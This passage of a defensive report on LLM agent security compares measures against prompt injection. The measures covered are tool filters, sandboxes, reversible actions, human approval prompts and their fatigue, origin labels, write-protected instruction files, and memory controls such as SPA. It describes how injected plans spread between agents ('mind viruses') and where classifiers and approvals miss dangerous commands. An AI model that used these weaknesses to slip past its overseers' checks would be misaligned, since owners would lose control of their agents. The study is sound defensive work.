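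A model can choose the permissions, as long as it does so before reading untrusted text. Costa and colleagues tested a defence called Tool Filter, in which the model starts by discarding every tool the task doesn't need. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20. But the mail agent would have to keep its sending tool, so it could still pass the plan on.

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do to the machine it runs on. It would stop the agent from deleting the owner's other files, but it wouldn't protect a mailbox that the owner has connected to the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxing can also save people time. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that letting Claude Code act freely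 inside a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

Another way to limit damage is to make actions reversible. The scaffold can move deleted messages to a recovery folder, keep old versions of files and hold outgoing mail for a few minutes. A recovery folder would have helped after several of Ash's mistakes, as long as Ash couldn't empty it. But these measures can't make a private message secret again after the stranger has read it. Holding mail helps only if somebody checks it before it goes out, and it is a nuisance when the owner needs to reply at once.

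### How often people approve without reading

Several of these designs ask a person to decide the hard cases. In the example, a careful owner would notice a request to send private messages to an unknown address. But people who see many requests often stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. The blog Hyrax relays more direct evidence from a test with dangerous commands, in which people stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) and an automated classifier stopped 937. People stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

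*Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) reported that automated review would become the default for three of Anthropic's plans on 14 August. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, so it is not a hard limit. These figures are second-hand and support a product decision by Anthropic.

Other studies help explain why people approve so many requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that did not explain the effect of a command contributed to 31. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, doesn't show what the script will do.

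*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often, so experience does not simply make people careless.

Letting users set rules beforehand may not solve the problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third wrote rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

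The group that set its own rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the model. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. No attacker influenced the agent, but a person who approves an unrequested payment from such an agent may also approve one from a deceived agent.

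Approval is likely to work better when requests are rare and specific. A prompt reading "Send 14 private messages to an address you have never used?" gives the owner much more information than "Allow the mail tool?" Microsoft proposes showing where untrusted data came from and who would gain access to the information. Approving a whole plan may also help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, though they may have disliked the proposed work rather than noticed a danger in it.

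In *Options, Not Clicks*, the tool ConLeash limited each "Always Allow" to a stated boundary, such as one folder or the email addresses of one company. People granted such limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary interface. The owner in the example could permanently allow emails to Lena without allowing emails to the stranger.

### Containing an injection between agents

Suppose the stranger's text does reach Lena's agent, perhaps inside the summary. Four further measures could limit what happens next.

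| Measure | What it stops in the example | What it leaves open | Legitimate use it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the origin of messages | Lena's agent acting on the text as if the owner had written it | False statements, and agents whose software ignores the mark | Acting directly on an outsider's request that a colleague forwards |
| Write-protect instruction files | The text becoming a standing instruction | Copies in emails, documents and ordinary notes | An agent saving a better procedure for itself |
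| Review what enters memory | The text or a link to the plan returning in a later session | Anything the agent does in the current session | Keeping notes without delay |
| Limit which agents can make contact | The plan reaching agents outside the permitted group | Spread within the group | Work with new partners |

A mark of origin has to survive when an agent rewrites the text. Wu and Gong's Distributed Sentinel performed much worse without such marks, but that test concerned leaks of confidential facts rather than injections. Microsoft's prototype sends labels with MCP tool calls and results so the labels can pass between systems. Software that doesn't understand the labels can still exchange the data, which makes adoption easier, but the protection can be lost when data passes through that software.

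The evidence for write-protecting instruction files is indirect. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents passed on a mind virus much less often when it was stored outside SOUL.md. Preventing agents from editing SOUL.md should therefore slow the spread but not stop it. The owner could still edit the file through a separate program that the agent can't use.

Girrens and Wang tested a way to control memory without a person reading every entry. Their system, SPA, fixes a complete plan before using any tool, as CaMeL does, and keeps the labelled results for later requests. When the owner makes a new request, the planner receives only a description of each stored item, such as "project plan". The stored text becomes available only when the plan runs, and it is still labelled untrusted. Saving the stranger's instructions on Monday therefore does not allow them to influence Tuesday's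 plan.

Girrens and Wang converted AgentDojo's tasks into sequences of requests that depend on earlier results. Attacks on SPA succeeded 0.2% of the time. Turning on the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because many legitimate actions depended on information from outside. The memory worked well even with the checks on, and later requests retrieved the stored result they needed in 89.9% of cases.

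Some experimental evidence also supports limiting contact between agents, since the mind viruses rarely got past a single agent placed between the original carrier and the rest of the team. A company could copy this arrangement by making its agents communicate through one coordinator. The coordinator would need the strictest limits, because an injection that took it over could reach every agent in the company.
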